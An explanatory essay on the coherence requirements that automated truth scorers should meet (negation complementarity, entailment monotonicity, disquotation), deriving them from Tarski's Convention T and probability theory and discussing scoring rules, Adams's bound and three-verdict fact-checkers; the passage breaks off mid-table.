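# Logical coherence requirements on automated truth scorers: negation, entailment and disquotation

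## What is a truth scorer, and what does Tarski's Convention T say?

An automated truth scorer is a system that takes a claim and returns a verdict or number meant to express whether the claim is true or how likely it is to be true. Other software then acts on the score, for instance by flagging the claim or passing a case to a human. Suppose a scorer compares a claim with a document. It returns 0.7 when asked whether the document supports the claim, and 0.6 when asked whether the document does not support it. Li, He and Li (2026) use these numbers in *Beyond Calibration* to illustrate a fault that the usual measures of quality can miss. The document either supports the claim or doesn't, so the two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. A program that accepts anything above 0.5 will accept both statements, and what it does next depends on how someone phrased the question.

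### Kinds of truth scorer

The simplest truth scorer is a language model (a program trained to predict text) that takes a claim and outputs "true" or "false", with no degrees in between. Several methods can get a number from the same model, and each is called a readout.

One readout uses the probability a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Li and his co-authors took the 100 most likely next tokens after a yes/no question, added up the probabilities of those that amount to "yes", did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. A similar readout shows the model a question with a proposed answer and divides the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Both calculations ensure that "yes" and "no" to *one* question sum to 1, but not that "yes" to a claim and "yes" to its negation do,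 because those are answers to two questions.

In a second readout, the model writes down a probability. In the version used in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), the model rates a hypothesis and its opposite from 0 to 10 in separate calls, and the method then normalises the two ratings. If normalising means dividing each rating by their sum, the final scores add up to 1 whatever the model wrote, and a tester who looked only at those scores would never find an inconsistency.

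A third readout measures how often a model's sampled answers agree, rather than using the confidence it reports. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) drew 16 answers to each question, had a model group those with the same meaning, and used the group's share of the 16 answers as the score, so a group of 12 would score 0.75. Reading that share as a probability of truth assumes that the spread of the samples reflects the model's uncertainty. They state this assumption explicitly and say it is usually left unstated. On the model they studied most closely, stated probabilities and token probabilities clustered at the extremes, while the sampling scores covered the whole range. Because readouts can differ this much, "the model's score" for a claim is ambiguous unless the readout is named.

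Some systems produce a probability as their main output. Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe, takes a description of a case and a declared question, and returns either a probability of "yes" or a distribution over listed options. Li and his co-authors call this type of system a typed-decision model.

Evidence-based fact-checkers take a claim and some text, and commonly return one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Many use an entailment classifier, a model that reads two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. With the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis, the label serves as a verdict. The score is relative to the evidence, so a false claim can be very well supported by a false document. "Not supported" is also a weaker verdict than "false". The faulty pair of 0.7 and 0.6 therefore concerns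 the statements "the evidence supports the claim" and "the evidence does not support the claim", which are exact opposites even when the evidence leaves the claim itself open.

Finally, a truth probe is a small classifier that computes a truth score from a language model's internal activations instead of its answers. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model produces while processing a sentence. Developers can train some probes without labelled examples, by rewarding scores for a claim and its negation that sum to nearly one. Because this training rewards the same property that the negation test checks, passing the test on similar sentences is weak evidence in the probe's favour.

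### Negation, entailment, probability, calibration

The negation of a claim is true exactly when the claim is false. The negation of "all the samples were contaminated" is "not all the samples were contaminated". "None of the samples were contaminated" is easily mistaken for the negation, but it is a stronger claim, and both it and the original are false if only some of the samples were contaminated.

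One claim entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses possible worlds to express this, saying that *f* entails *g* when *g* is true in every world where *f* is true. For example, "the bridge opened in May 1932" entails "the bridge opened in 1932", but not the reverse.

Here, a probability assignment divides a total weight of 1 among the ways the world could be. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the ways in which it is true.

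A scorer is calibrated on a collection of claims if its probabilities match how often the claims are true, so that 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true, 20% of those it scores at 0.2 are true, and so on for every value. Matta and his co-authors point out that this can be a weak requirement, because a scorer that always returns its own overall accuracy on the collection is perfectly calibrated there, even though it gives every question the same score.

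Their example can be extended to show the fault in the opening pair. Suppose the document supports the claim in 50 of 100 cases. The scorer always answers "is the claim supported?" with 0.5, which is calibrated. It answers "is the claim not supported?" with 0.9 in 50 cases, of which 45 are unsupported, and with 0.1 in the other 50, of which 5 are unsupported. That is calibrated too. But the two scores for each case should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.4 in half the cases and 0.6 in the rest. An evaluator who measured calibration on both questions would find it perfect and could miss this problem. The scores lack coherence, which is the agreement of a set of scores with at least one probability distribution over the ways the world could be.

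### Checking without an answer key

Measuring calibration or accuracy requires an answer key, a list of which claims are true, but checking the sum of the two scores does not. Let *p* be the probability that the evidence warrants for "the claim is supported". The scorer's errors are then |0.7 − *p*| for that statement and |0.6 − (1 − *p*)| for its negation, and they add up to at least 0.3 for every value of *p*. So we know, without reading the document, that at least one of the scores is off by 0.15 or more.

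Coherence checks don't require correct labels, which makes them attractive when answers are expensive or don't exist yet, as with forecasts. They are also cheap. Li and colleagues asked Jev ten logically linked questions about each of 160 items, repeated every question once, and added one bundled request per item. The 3,360 calls cost less than eight US cents in total, and none of the checks used the correct label.

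The other attraction is that answer keys can be bad. Part of that study used ChaosNLI, a collection of premise–hypothesis pairs for which 100 people each chose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. In the sample of 100 pairs, the median entropy of the human labels, a measure of how divided people were, was 1.11 bits. An even split between two labels gives exactly 1 bit, so the annotators were more divided than that on at least half of the pairs. An accuracy figure that takes the majority label as the truth hides this disagreement. Published keys also leak. Nineteen of the 60 medical items in the study belong to a public benchmark on which Jev's developer may have evaluated or tuned the model, so Li and his co-authors reported those items separately.

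I would not call these checks free of human judgment, though, and the ChaosNLI figures show why.

Someone still has to decide whether two sentences are opposites or whether one entails the other, and the hundred annotators disagreed about entailment. The checks are safest where the wording settles the relation. Li and colleagues settled it by stating in each question that exactly one of three labels applies. A clash between scores proves an error, but a scorer can avoid clashes and still be useless. For example, a scorer that returns 0.5 for everything produces no clash between a claim and its negation.

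### Tarski's problem and the T-schema

Part of the reason a score meant to be about truth should obey such rules goes back to Alfred Tarski (1901–1983), a Polish logician who in 1933 published a long study of the notion of a true sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, he wanted to settle what a satisfactory definition of "true sentence" for a given formal language would have to achieve, and then to show that such definitions exist for a range of languages. His main worked example was a very small language. Corcoran and Weber's *Tarski's Convention T* describes its whole vocabulary as variables standing for classes of things, a sign for "is included in", and signs for "not", "or" and "for all".

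Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, explained the idea with an English sentence:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The quotation marks keep this from being empty. They form the name of a sentence, so the left side is about a piece of language, while the right side is about snow. The general pattern is the T-schema: "A" is true if and only if A, where A can be any sentence of the language. Tarski regarded each instance as a partial definition of truth, which explains what the truth of that one sentence consists in. A full definition has to cover every instance.

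The two sides can belong to different languages. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white. Here German is the object language, the one being discussed, and English is the metalanguage, the one used to discuss it. The metalanguage needs a name for every sentence of the object language and a way to express that sentence's meaning. Tarski kept out the liar sentence, which asserts its own falsity, by allowing the word "true" only in the metalanguage.

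Convention T is Tarski's test for a proposed definition of truth. The definition must be formally correct, which means, among other things, that it does not use the word "true" to explain "true". It must also imply every instance of the T-schema for the language, and that only sentences are true.

For example, an object language might have just two sentences, "snow is white" and "snow is green". We can define a sentence as true if and only if either it is "snow is white" and snow is white, or it is "snow is green" and snow is green. Both instances of the T-schema follow, so the definition satisfies Convention T. Tarski carried out the same construction for an imagined language of 1,000 sentences in *Truth and Proof* (1969). Convention T rules out a definition on which an expression is true if and only if it is identical with itself. Everything is identical with itself, so "snow is green"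 would be true, and the T-schema would then require snow to be green, which it is not.

A subtler failure matters more for truth scorers. A definition can be correct about which sentences are true and still not be adequate in Tarski's sense, a point Corcoran and Weber stress about his text. For example, a definition might call a sentence true if and only if a certain encyclopedia contains it. Even if the encyclopedia happens to contain all the true sentences of the language and no others, the definition fails Convention T, because nothing about the colour of snow *follows* from a definition that mentions only an encyclopedia. Defining a sentence as true if and only if a certain scorer rates it above 0.5 fails for the same reason, even if the scorer never errs.

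### From definitions to scores

Convention T does not apply to truth scorers as it stands. Tarski used it to test definitions of truth for formal languages, whereas a truth scorer is not a definition and the claims it scores are in English, which is not a formal language. Anyone who derives requirements on scores from Tarski's work needs to justify extending it to this case.

Tarski held that the problem of defining truth has a precise meaning only for languages with an exactly specified structure, and that any solution for a natural language is approximate. This means replacing the language, or the part of interest, with a specified language that differs from it as little as possible. In 1969 he listed some of the obstacles in English: the grammar does not fix which strings of words are sentences, English allows endlessly many sentences, and it contains the word "true" itself.

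A test of a scorer can avoid most of this, since it needs only a batch of claims and not the whole of English. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) requires little structure of a finite set of sentences, whether they come from a natural or a formal language. Each sentence must have a negation, and consistency must behave classically. This means that a sentence and its negation are inconsistent, any part of a consistent set is consistent, and every consistent set can be extended to a consistent set that contains one member of every sentence–negation pair. Entailment needs no further structure, because a set entails a sentence exactly when adding the sentence's negation makes the set inconsistent. Plain dated claims about bridges and rivers plausibly meet these conditions, but vague claims are a harder case.

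The second condition of Convention T has a practical counterpart in testing scorers. A scorer will typically return a number for any input, including questions and strings such as "the sun exceeds seven", which Corcoran and Weber say one can neither affirm nor deny coherently. A tester has to remove such inputs before checking any sums.

People who read the scores may not use "true" in Tarski's way. Tarski thought that people mostly do, and cited a survey he had heard about in a discussion. In it, 15% of those questioned agreed that "true" means for them "agreeing with reality", while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. This is weak evidence, and he gave no sample size. Still, a fact-checker that called "it is snowing" true but withheld judgment on whether it is snowing would probably confuse its users.

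The more fundamental difference is between a definition and a guess. The T-schema cannot be used to find out which sentences are true. Tarski's example was a book review containing the sentence "Not every sentence in this book is true". The schema gives the condition under which the reviewer is right, but one has to read the book to find out whether he is. Tarski also accepted that his definition provides no universal criterion of truth, and that nobody is likely to find one. A truth scorer is a fallible attempt at a criterion, and the schema cannot be used to check its verdict on any single claim.

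The part of Convention T that carries over to truth scorers is a constraint on pairs of verdicts. Tarski observed in 1944 that whoever asserts or rejects "snow is white" must be ready to do the same with the sentence "'snow is white' is true". This holds whatever the colour of snow or the grounds for the assertion, so a tester can apply it without an answer key, as with the sum of 0.7 and 0.6.

His observation is about outright assertion, but most scorers return degrees. Applying it to them requires reading a score as the probability that the claim is true. Whoever builds or uses the scorer has to assume this, because it does not follow from any theorem of Tarski's. If the scores only rank claims by how doubtful they are, the sum of two scores means nothing, and scoring a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6 is not a mistake. But even a ranking is wrong if it places a claim above something that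 the claim entails.

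## Which requirements must a truth score meet, and why?

Let t(A) be the score that a truth scorer gives to a claim A, a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The requirements are then:

- Negation complementarity: t(A) + t(not-A) = 1.
- Entailment monotonicity: if A entails B, then t(A) ≤ t(B).
- Disquotation: t("A" is true) = t(A).

A scorer breaks negation complementarity if it gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, which should sum to 1. It breaks entailment monotonicity if it gives 0.8 to "the bridge opened in May 1932" and 0.6 to "the bridge opened in 1932", because the first claim entails the second. Monotonicity also requires equal scores for paraphrases, since they entail each other. A scorer breaks disquotation if it gives 0.8 to "the bridge opened in 1932" and 0.6 to "'the bridge opened in 1932' is true".

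### Deriving the requirements for true/false verdicts

In the simplest case, a scorer returns only 1 or 0. If it is never wrong, t(A) is 1 when A is true and 0 when it is not, and all three requirements follow from instances of the T-schema and classical logic.

For negation complementarity:

1. "A" is true if and only if A. (T-schema for A)
2. "Not-A" is true if and only if not-A. (T-schema for not-A)
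3. "A" is not true if and only if not-A. (from line 1)
4. "Not-A" is true if and only if "A" is not true. (from lines 2 and 3)

In classical logic, "A" is either true or not true. By line 4, exactly one of "A" and "not A" is therefore true, so one gets a score of 1, the other gets 0, and the scores add up to 1.

For entailment monotonicity, suppose that A entails B:

1. If "A" is true, then A. (half of the T-schema for A)
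2. If A, then B. (because A entails B)
3. If B, then "B" is true. (half of the T-schema for B)
4. If "A" is true, then "B" is true. (from lines 1 to 3)

So the scorer never gives 1 to A and 0 to B, which is the only pair of verdicts that would break the requirement.

Disquotation needs more care because the sentence "'A' is true" already contains the word "true". Tarski allowed that word only in a metalanguage, so when we call this sentence true, our "true" must belong to a further language above that one. We write true₁ for the lower word, true₂ for the upper one, and S for the sentence "'A' is true₁".

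1. S is true₂ if and only if "A" is true₁. (T-schema for S)
2. "A" is true₁ if and only if A. (T-schema for A, lower word)
3. "A" is true₂ if and only if A. (T-schema for A, upper word)
4. S is true₂ if and only if "A" is true₂. (from lines 1 to 3)

The requirements can conflict when a single word "true" applies to all sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) notes that two general laws, one for negation and one for sentences of the form "'A' is true", contradict each other once a language can talk about its own sentences. The liar sentence causes the contradiction. The derivation above therefore covers only claims that do not contain "true".

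A scorer that is never wrong meets all three requirements, so a scorer that breaks one of them is wrong at least once.

### Single claims and general laws

Each derivation concerns one claim or one pair of claims. Tarski noticed that the T-schema does not prove general laws, such as the law that for *every* sentence, either it or its negation is true.

This is because a proof has finitely many lines and so can use only finitely many instances of the schema. Those instances constrain the word "true" only for the sentences they mention. Suppose someone interprets "true" correctly for those sentences and applies it to nothing else. Every instance in the proof then holds, but for countless other sentences neither the sentence nor its negation counts as true, so the proof can't have established the general law. Zhang and Horsten (2023) describe this difficulty for Paul Horwich's minimalism, a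 theory of truth built from instances of the schema. Many philosophers think the theory cannot even prove that every proposition of the form "if p, then p" is true.

Tarski's definitions avoid the problem because they contain rules that cover all sentences at once. Logicians have since turned these rules into axioms, which they call compositional because they determine the truth of a compound sentence from the truth of its parts. One of them is the general law for negation: for every sentence A of the language, the negation of A is true if and only if A is not true. In 2001 the logician Volker Halbach showed that, for arithmetic, the compositional axioms can be derived from the instances, in a form that also covers formulas with variables, by adding the principle that whatever the theory proves is so.

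The general law for entailment requires still stronger axioms. In 1981 Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan found interpretations of the compositional axioms for arithmetic in which a sentence of the form "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 ..." counts as true although each part is false. The sentence is longer than anything one could write down, because these interpretations contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Logicians can exclude such cases by adding an axiom that whatever follows logically from true sentences is true, but the resulting theory proves arithmetical statements that the original axioms of arithmetic do not.

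A tester can ignore these complications because a batch of claims is finite, and the tester needs only the instances of the requirements that cover those claims. The complications matter to anyone who wants to say that truth obeys the requirements for every sentence of a language.

### In what sense the requirements are necessary

It is easy to mistake what these requirements are necessary for. On the usual reading of Convention T, a definition of truth is adequate if and only if it implies every instance of the T-schema. In *Theories of Truth and Convention T*, the philosopher Douglas Patterson separates this into two claims. The first is that implying the instances is *sufficient* for an adequate account of truth. This claim is a common part of deflationary theories, which hold that the instances exhaust what there is to say about truth. The second is that implying them is *necessary*.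 Patterson thinks that people often assume this, and that opponents of deflationism have to deny it.

Those opponents, whom philosophers call inflationists, think that truth has a nature, such as correspondence to the facts. Such a theory might not imply the instances. For example, "A sentence is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact" does not mention snow. To derive "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", one also needs the claim that "snow is white" corresponds to a fact exactly when snow is white, and the theory of truth may leave that claim to a theory of meaning.

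Patterson (2006), in *Tarski on the necessity reading of convention t*, argues that Tarski was not committed to the necessity claim either. Tarski's results about the indefinability of truth do not depend on it, and he does not mention it when he later presents them in *Undecidable Theories*.

The three requirements hold even if Patterson is right, because the derivations above assumed only that the instances of the schema are true, not that a theory of truth must imply them. There is much less disagreement about whether the instances are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), inflationists accept that we learn something about truth from the schema but deny that we learn everything from it, and they go on to explain why its instances hold. An inflationist who agrees with Patterson can therefore accept all three requirements. The requirements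 are "necessary" in the sense that a scorer cannot break one without making an error, so they apply to scores and not to theories of truth.

### From verdicts to scores between 0 and 1

The derivations assume a scorer that is never wrong and returns only 1 or 0, so they do not yet apply to most real scorers, which can return scores like 0.7. The usual way to extend them is to treat a graded score as an average of true/false verdicts.

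The weights are those of a probability assignment, so a claim scores the total weight of the possible true/false combinations in which it is true. The two claims about the bridge have three possible combinations, because the one with the month entails the other:

| Opened in May 1932 | Opened in 1932 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.5 |
| false | true | 0.2 |
| false | false | 0.3 |

"The bridge opened in May 1932" then scores 0.5, and "the bridge opened in 1932" scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Their negations score 0.5 and 0.3.

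Different weights would change the numbers, but the requirements would still hold because they hold in every row. In each row, the verdicts on a claim and its negation add up to 1, so their weighted averages do too. If A entails B, the verdict on A is never higher than the verdict on B in any row, so its average isn't higher either. If "'A' is true" has the same verdict as A in every row, the two averages are equal.

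A set of scores that is a weighted average of possible true/false combinations is coherent by definition. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with proving the converse, that every coherent set of scores is such an average.

Disquotation for a single true/false verdict only requires the T-schema to hold in the actual world, but for an average the schema has to hold in every row that has any weight. It might not, because the sentence "snow is white" could have meant something else, such as that grass is red. Snow could then be white while the sentence was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Tarski himself regarded instances of the schema as contingent.

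This possibility matters when a scorer is unsure what a sentence means, though hardly at all for an English speaker reading a plain English sentence. Someone who knows no German can, without any confusion, be certain that snow is white and quite uncertain whether "Schnee ist weiss" is true. Disquotation for graded scores therefore requires the sentence's meaning to stay fixed across the rows. Another way to get the same result is to apply "true" to the proposition the sentence expresses and ask for the score of "the proposition that snow is white is true".

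### What the number stands for

The averaging argument depends on reading a score as the probability that a claim is true. People also use numbers between 0 and 1 for other purposes, some of which do not support all of the requirements.

| Reading of the score | Negation complementarity | Entailment monotonicity | Disquotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of truth | yes | yes | yes, if meanings stay fixed |
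| Degree of truth | yes | not for every classical entailment | yes, unless "true" means "completely true" |
| Amount of supporting evidence | no | yes | yes |
| Increase in probability due to new evidence | no | no | yes |

Fuzzy logic, which logicians developed partly to handle vague words, assigns degrees of truth to statements. If we know that a man is 178 cm tall, no fact about his height remains uncertain, but "he is tall" might still seem only half true. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, the degree of "not-A" is 1 minus the degree of A, so negation complementarity holds by definition. The degree of "A or B" is the larger of the two degrees. So if "he is tall" has degree 0.5, then "he is tall or he is not tall" also has degree 0.5, whereas its probability would be 1.

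This breaks entailment monotonicity in its classical form. In classical logic, every claim entails "he is tall or he is not tall", because that sentence cannot be false. So if "The bridge opened in 1932" is completely true, it has degree 1 but entails a sentence of degree 0.5. Fuzzy logicians avoid this by redefining entailment so that the degree can never drop from premise to conclusion. A tester who reads scores as degrees has to use only the entailments that meet this narrower definition.

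A score can also measure how much evidence supports a claim, with 0 meaning none. If there is no evidence either way, a claim and its negation can both score 0, so negation complementarity fails. The belief functions that the statistician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s work this way. The two scores may add up to less than 1, but monotonicity holds, because any evidence for "the bridge opened in May 1932" supports "the bridge opened in 1932" at least as much.

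Monotonicity fails if the score measures how much new evidence *raises* the probability of a claim. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and tells us that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/26, while the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13. So the evidence supports "it is the ace of spades" but not "it is an ace", although the first claim entails the second. A scorer that compares claims with documents could show this pattern, even if its arithmetic is correct, if it measures how much the document raises a claim's probability.

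A sum other than 1 is therefore an error only under some readings. Most of what follows uses the probability reading, because developers usually present scores that way and a software cut-off at 0.5 makes sense only under that reading or a similar one.

### The accuracy argument

The derivation from averages shows that probabilities of truth must obey the requirements, but not what someone loses by giving scores that are not averages of this kind. De Finetti answered this with two definitions of coherence, which *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains. One uses bets, in which incoherent probabilities allow a sure loss, and the other uses squared error. The argument from squared error is more useful for truth scorers because they make claims and don't place bets.

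Take the difference between each score and the correct verdict, 1 or 0, square it, and add up the results. This total is known as the Brier score, and lower is better. If a scorer gives 0.7 to A and 0.6 to not-A, the errors are:

| Scores for A and not-A | Total error if A is true | Total error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

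Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 give an error that is 0.045 smaller, whether A is true or false. So a scorer that returned 0.7 and 0.6 could have had a smaller error without any more information about A. One set of scores *dominates* another when its error is smaller in every possible case.

We can see why this happens by plotting the two scores as the point (0.7, 0.6). The correct answer is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between them. The point on the line nearest to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both ends.

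The same reasoning supports entailment monotonicity. Predd and colleagues give an example in which an event E cannot happen without an event F. A forecaster who gives 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F violates the requirement by scoring E above F. The error is 0.205 if both happen, 1.105 if only F happens and 1.205 if neither does. With 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F, the errors fall to 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17, in the same order. Scores of 0.75 for both also give a smaller error in every case, at 0.125, 0.625 and 1.125.

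Their theorem applies to any finite list of claims. Every incoherent set of scores has a coherent alternative that dominates it, and no alternative to a coherent set does at least as well in every case. This holds for squared error and every other continuous error measure that is *proper*. A measure is proper if forecasters minimise their expected error by announcing their real probability, and only by announcing it. For example, someone who thinks a claim 0.6 likely expects a squared error of 0.24 if they announce 0.6, and 0.2425 if they announce 0.65.

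The argument depends on the restriction to proper measures. The plain distance between score and verdict, without squaring, is not proper. The same person expects a distance of 0.48 from announcing 0.6, 0.47 from announcing 0.65, and only 0.4 from announcing 1. Measured by plain distance, the opening pair of 0.7 and 0.6 has a total error of 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if A is false. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 have exactly the same errors. For any pair of scores for a claim and its negation, the total error if the claim is true and the total error if it is false add up to 2, so no pair can dominate another.

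Someone who insists on plain distance could therefore reject the accuracy argument. But they would have to accept that a scorer does best on their measure by rounding every probability above 0.5 up to 1, and it is then hard to see why they wanted graded scores. The argument is most persuasive to people who already want a score to express a probability. It would not persuade someone who reads scores as amounts of evidence, because they would not agree that, whatever the evidence, the ideal score is 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one.

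The continuity condition is less of a worry in practice because squared error is continuous. Mathematicians have still tried to weaken it. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) looks for the weakest condition that guarantees a dominating rival.

### Arguments with several premises

Entailment monotonicity covers a single premise, but many entailments need two or more. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "the tunnel opened after the bridge" together entail "the tunnel opened in 1932 or later", but neither does so alone. The conclusion may score lower than both premises, since an error in either is enough to undermine it.

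The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much lower. Call the difference between a score and 1 its shortfall. For coherent scores, the shortfall of the conclusion is at most the sum of the shortfalls of the premises:

1 − t(B) ≤ (1 − t(A₁)) + (1 − t(A₂)) + ... + (1 − t(Aₙ))

The formula holds because every true/false combination that makes the conclusion false also makes at least one premise false. The total weight of the combinations where the conclusion is false therefore cannot exceed the weight where each premise is false, added up over the premises. If two premises score 0.9 and 0.8, the conclusion can fall short of 1 by at most 0.1 + 0.2, so it must score at least 0.7. With one premise, the formula reduces to entailment monotonicity.

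The bound weakens as premises accumulate, and the lottery paradox shows that it can eventually allow a conclusion to score 0. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, as does the same claim about every other ticket. Together the 1,000 claims entail that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. The premises' shortfalls add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound allows this conclusion to score 0. For the first ten tickets alone, the shortfalls add up to 0.01, so "none of the first ten tickets will win" must score at least 0.99.

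The same arithmetic underlies the preface paradox, in which an author has good grounds for every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that the book contains mistakes. Suppose a fact-checker splits a document into 300 claims and gives each a score of 0.99. The shortfalls from 1 add up to 3, so the bound allows a score as low as 0 for the claim that the whole document is correct. If the claims were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

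This means that software can turn coherent scores into contradictory verdicts. If the scores are coherent and a program accepts every claim above 0.5, it will never accept both a claim and its negation, and whenever it accepts a claim, it will also accept everything that claim entails by itself. But in the lottery it accepts "this ticket will lose" for every ticket and also accepts that one ticket will win, and those claims can't all be true. A higher cut-off doesn't prevent this, because for any cut-off below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction. So contradictory verdicts don't prove that the scores are incoherent, unless the program accepts both a claim and its negation, or accepts a claim but not something it entails.

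### Scores that meet all three requirements and are still incoherent

Suppose an entailment classifier assigns one of three labels, entailment, contradiction or neutral, and exactly one is correct. It gives each label a score of 0.38 and each label's negation, such as "the label is not entailment", a score of 0.62.

Each label scores 0.38 and its negation scores 0.62, so negation complementarity holds because the two scores add up to 1. Entailment monotonicity also holds, because each label entails the negation of every other label and scores lower than that negation. For example, "the label is entailment" (0.38) entails "the label is not contradiction" (0.62). Disquotation holds if the scorer gives each claim the same score with "it is true that" in front of it. But the scores for the three labels add up to 1.14. Exactly one label is right in every possible case, so any weighted average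 over those cases gives the labels a total of 1.

These scores even satisfy Adams's bound for all valid arguments whose premises and conclusion are among the six claims. For example, "not entailment" and "not contradiction" together entail "neutral". The scores of the two premises fall short of 1 by a total of 0.76, so "neutral" has to score at least 0.24, and it scores 0.38.

The accuracy argument does apply to this fault. With each of the three labels scored at 0.38, the total squared error is 0.62² + 0.38² + 0.38², or about 0.673, whichever label is correct. Scoring each label at one third would always reduce the error slightly, to about 0.667.

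The requirements leave out *additivity*, which says that if two claims cannot both be true, the score of "one or the other is true" must be the sum of their scores. "Entailment or contradiction" means the same as "not neutral", so by the rule for paraphrases it should score 0.62, but by additivity it should score 0.38 + 0.38 = 0.76.

The three requirements are enough to guarantee coherence in smaller cases. If a scorer assesses only a claim and its negation, scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 are always coherent. The same is true for two claims where A entails B, together with their negations. If A scores *a* and B scores *b*, with *a* no greater than *b*, we can give weight *a* to the case where both are true, *b* − *a* to the case where only B is true, and 1 − *b* to the case where neither is. The requirements are no longer enough when there are three exclusive options, which is the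 number of verdicts that most evidence-based fact-checkers return. Someone who tests only pairs of claims can miss the resulting incoherence.

### Do such requirements apply to a system without beliefs?

Philosophers usually defend coherence as a norm of rational belief. An obvious objection is that a language model has no beliefs, so the norm does not apply to it.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) partly accepts this objection. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of norms that apply to them. Those norms don't apply to a toaster, so it is arational rather than irrational, and the paper holds that language models that have only learned to predict text are arational too.

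Their reason is that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas some other states that represent the world are not. For example, someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant isn't making a mistake if they aren't one. Even if a text-predicting model's internal states represent the world, they are good or bad according to how well they help predict text. The text it learns from contains contradictions, so a model that learned it well might assign more than 0.5 to both a claim and its negation. On this view, requiring such a model to be coherent would mean requiring it to predict text less well.

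Hofweber and his co-authors think that further training can change this. Developers often reward a model for truthful answers, which may make truth part of the purpose of its internal states. If so, the accuracy argument applies to the model as it does to people. To measure how strongly a model believes a claim, Hofweber and his co-authors use a yes/no readout that counts every way of assenting or dissenting. They deliberately leave negation complementarity out of their definition of this measure. If a model agreed that not-p more readily than it disagreed that p, they would treat this as a flaw in the model's rationality rather than an error in their measurement.

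This reply has gaps, some of which Hofweber and his co-authors point out themselves. People who rate a model's answers reward what they *believe* to be true, which is not quite the same as rewarding truth. A model with further training is also still subject to the earlier aim of predicting text. If it is inconsistent, we cannot easily tell whether the training failed to make it coherent or it accurately learned incoherent text. Separating these explanations would require controlling how coherent the training text is. Hofweber and his co-authors report that a companion study did this with partly artificial data, and that the model's internal probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in the text.

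Another reply applies the norm to the *use* of the score, without assuming that the scorer has beliefs. The calculation with 0.7 and 0.6 involved only those two numbers and whether A is true. Anyone who treats the scores for A and its negation as probabilities of truth has a reason to object when they add up to 1.3, because other scores would have been more accurate whether or not A is true. Similarly, if a kitchen scale shows 200 grams for the flour, 100 grams for the sugar and 350 grams for both together, the cook knows that at least one reading is wrong without assuming that the scale has beliefs.

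A score can therefore be right as a prediction of text but wrong as the probability that a claim is true. Suppose people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so that in the training text 70% of the answers to "is it so?" are "yes", and so are 60% of the answers to "is it not so?". A model that gives 0.7 and 0.6 has predicted the text perfectly, but a developer would be wrong to present these numbers as the probabilities that the two claims are true.

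The reply from use seems to me the better of the two for truth scorers, because it covers entailment classifiers and truth probes as well as language models and does not depend on how a system was trained. It does not establish whether a model is irrational, which Hofweber and his co-authors wanted to know because rationality helps to explain and predict what a system does. Which requirements it supports also depends on how people use the scores. If they use them only to rank claims, it supports entailment monotonicity but not negation complementarity.

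## When may a claim and its negation both score low?

A score that measures how well evidence supports a claim can correctly be low for both the claim and its negation. For example, a document about the fish in a river supports neither the claim "the bridge opened in 1932" nor its negation, so a fact-checker given that document should score both low. A tester who required the two scores to add up to 1 would mark these correct scores as an error.

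### The rule for three verdicts

Let S(A), R(A) and N(A) be the probabilities that a scorer gives to the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" for a claim A. With the evidence held fixed, they should meet two conditions:

- S(A) + R(A) + N(A) = 1.
- S(not-A) = R(A), and R(not-A) = S(A).

The second condition holds because evidence refutes a claim exactly when it supports the claim's negation. It follows that N(not-A) = N(A).

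Now replace the document about fish with one that says work on the bridge began in the spring of 1929 and that the builders expected to need three years. A scorer might return:

| Claim | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| The bridge did not open in 1932 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

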